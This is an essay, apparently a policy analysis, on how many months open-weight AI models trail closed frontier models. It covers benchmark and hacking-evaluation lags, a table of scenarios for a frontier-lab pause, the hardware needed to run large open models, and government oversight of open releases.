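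Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, and researchers usually express the difference as a time lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since scored 368. The lag used to be much longer. On tests compiled by SemiAnalysis, open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, until July 2024.

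The estimate varies with the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a larger gap on private benchmarks than on public ones, presumably because developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen. The gap is also larger in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What researchers tested | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
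|---|---|---|
| General ability, first months of 2026 | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks, in the LessWrong post | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks, in the same post | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

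The ability to complete long tasks without supervision matters most for agents, and models can differ widely in it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

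Suppose open-weight models trail the frontier by four months and all the frontier labs stop improving their models for a year. How much this limits hobbyists depends on whether open-weight developers can keep improving their models on their own. The figures below show the best model anyone outside the labs could use, in months of progress beyond today's frontier.

| Months since the labs stopped | If the labs had not stopped | Open-weight makers continue at the same pace | Open-weight makers can't pass the labs |
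|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

If the labs made no progress for a year while open-weight makers kept their current pace, the best available model would end up only four months behind where it would have been, and a longer halt wouldn't add to that delay. If open-weight makers can't get ahead of the labs, the delay would be the full year. Short delays work in either case. If every lab copied Anthropic's delay of about six weeks, it would end before open-weight models could catch up.

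The truth probably lies between these cases. Amodei argues that distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier but can't take them past it, and that Chinese companies lack the chips to overtake. His argument supports the export controls he wants, and if he is right, a slowdown at the American labs would also be more effective. But Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM, greatly improved its models' hacking ability without training a new base model. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, all the gains over the previous version came from later stages of training. It is unclear how much of that depended on other companies' models.

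Hobbyists also need somewhere to run the strongest open models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than any laptop has. Most hobbyists would have to rent a copy from a hosting company. That company could refuse them, but another would probably accept them. A model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes and fits on a powerful laptop. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so someone working entirely at home is further behind than the table of lags suggests.

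The makers of open-weight models have shown a little restraint. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai then released them under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late October Epoch AI had shown that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Two weeks was evidently too short to remove the danger, and Z.ai has no obligation to delay its next release.

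Governments have put little pressure on these companies to wait. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models reportedly leaves out open ones. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad. But Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that open-source technology would get that approval automatically.
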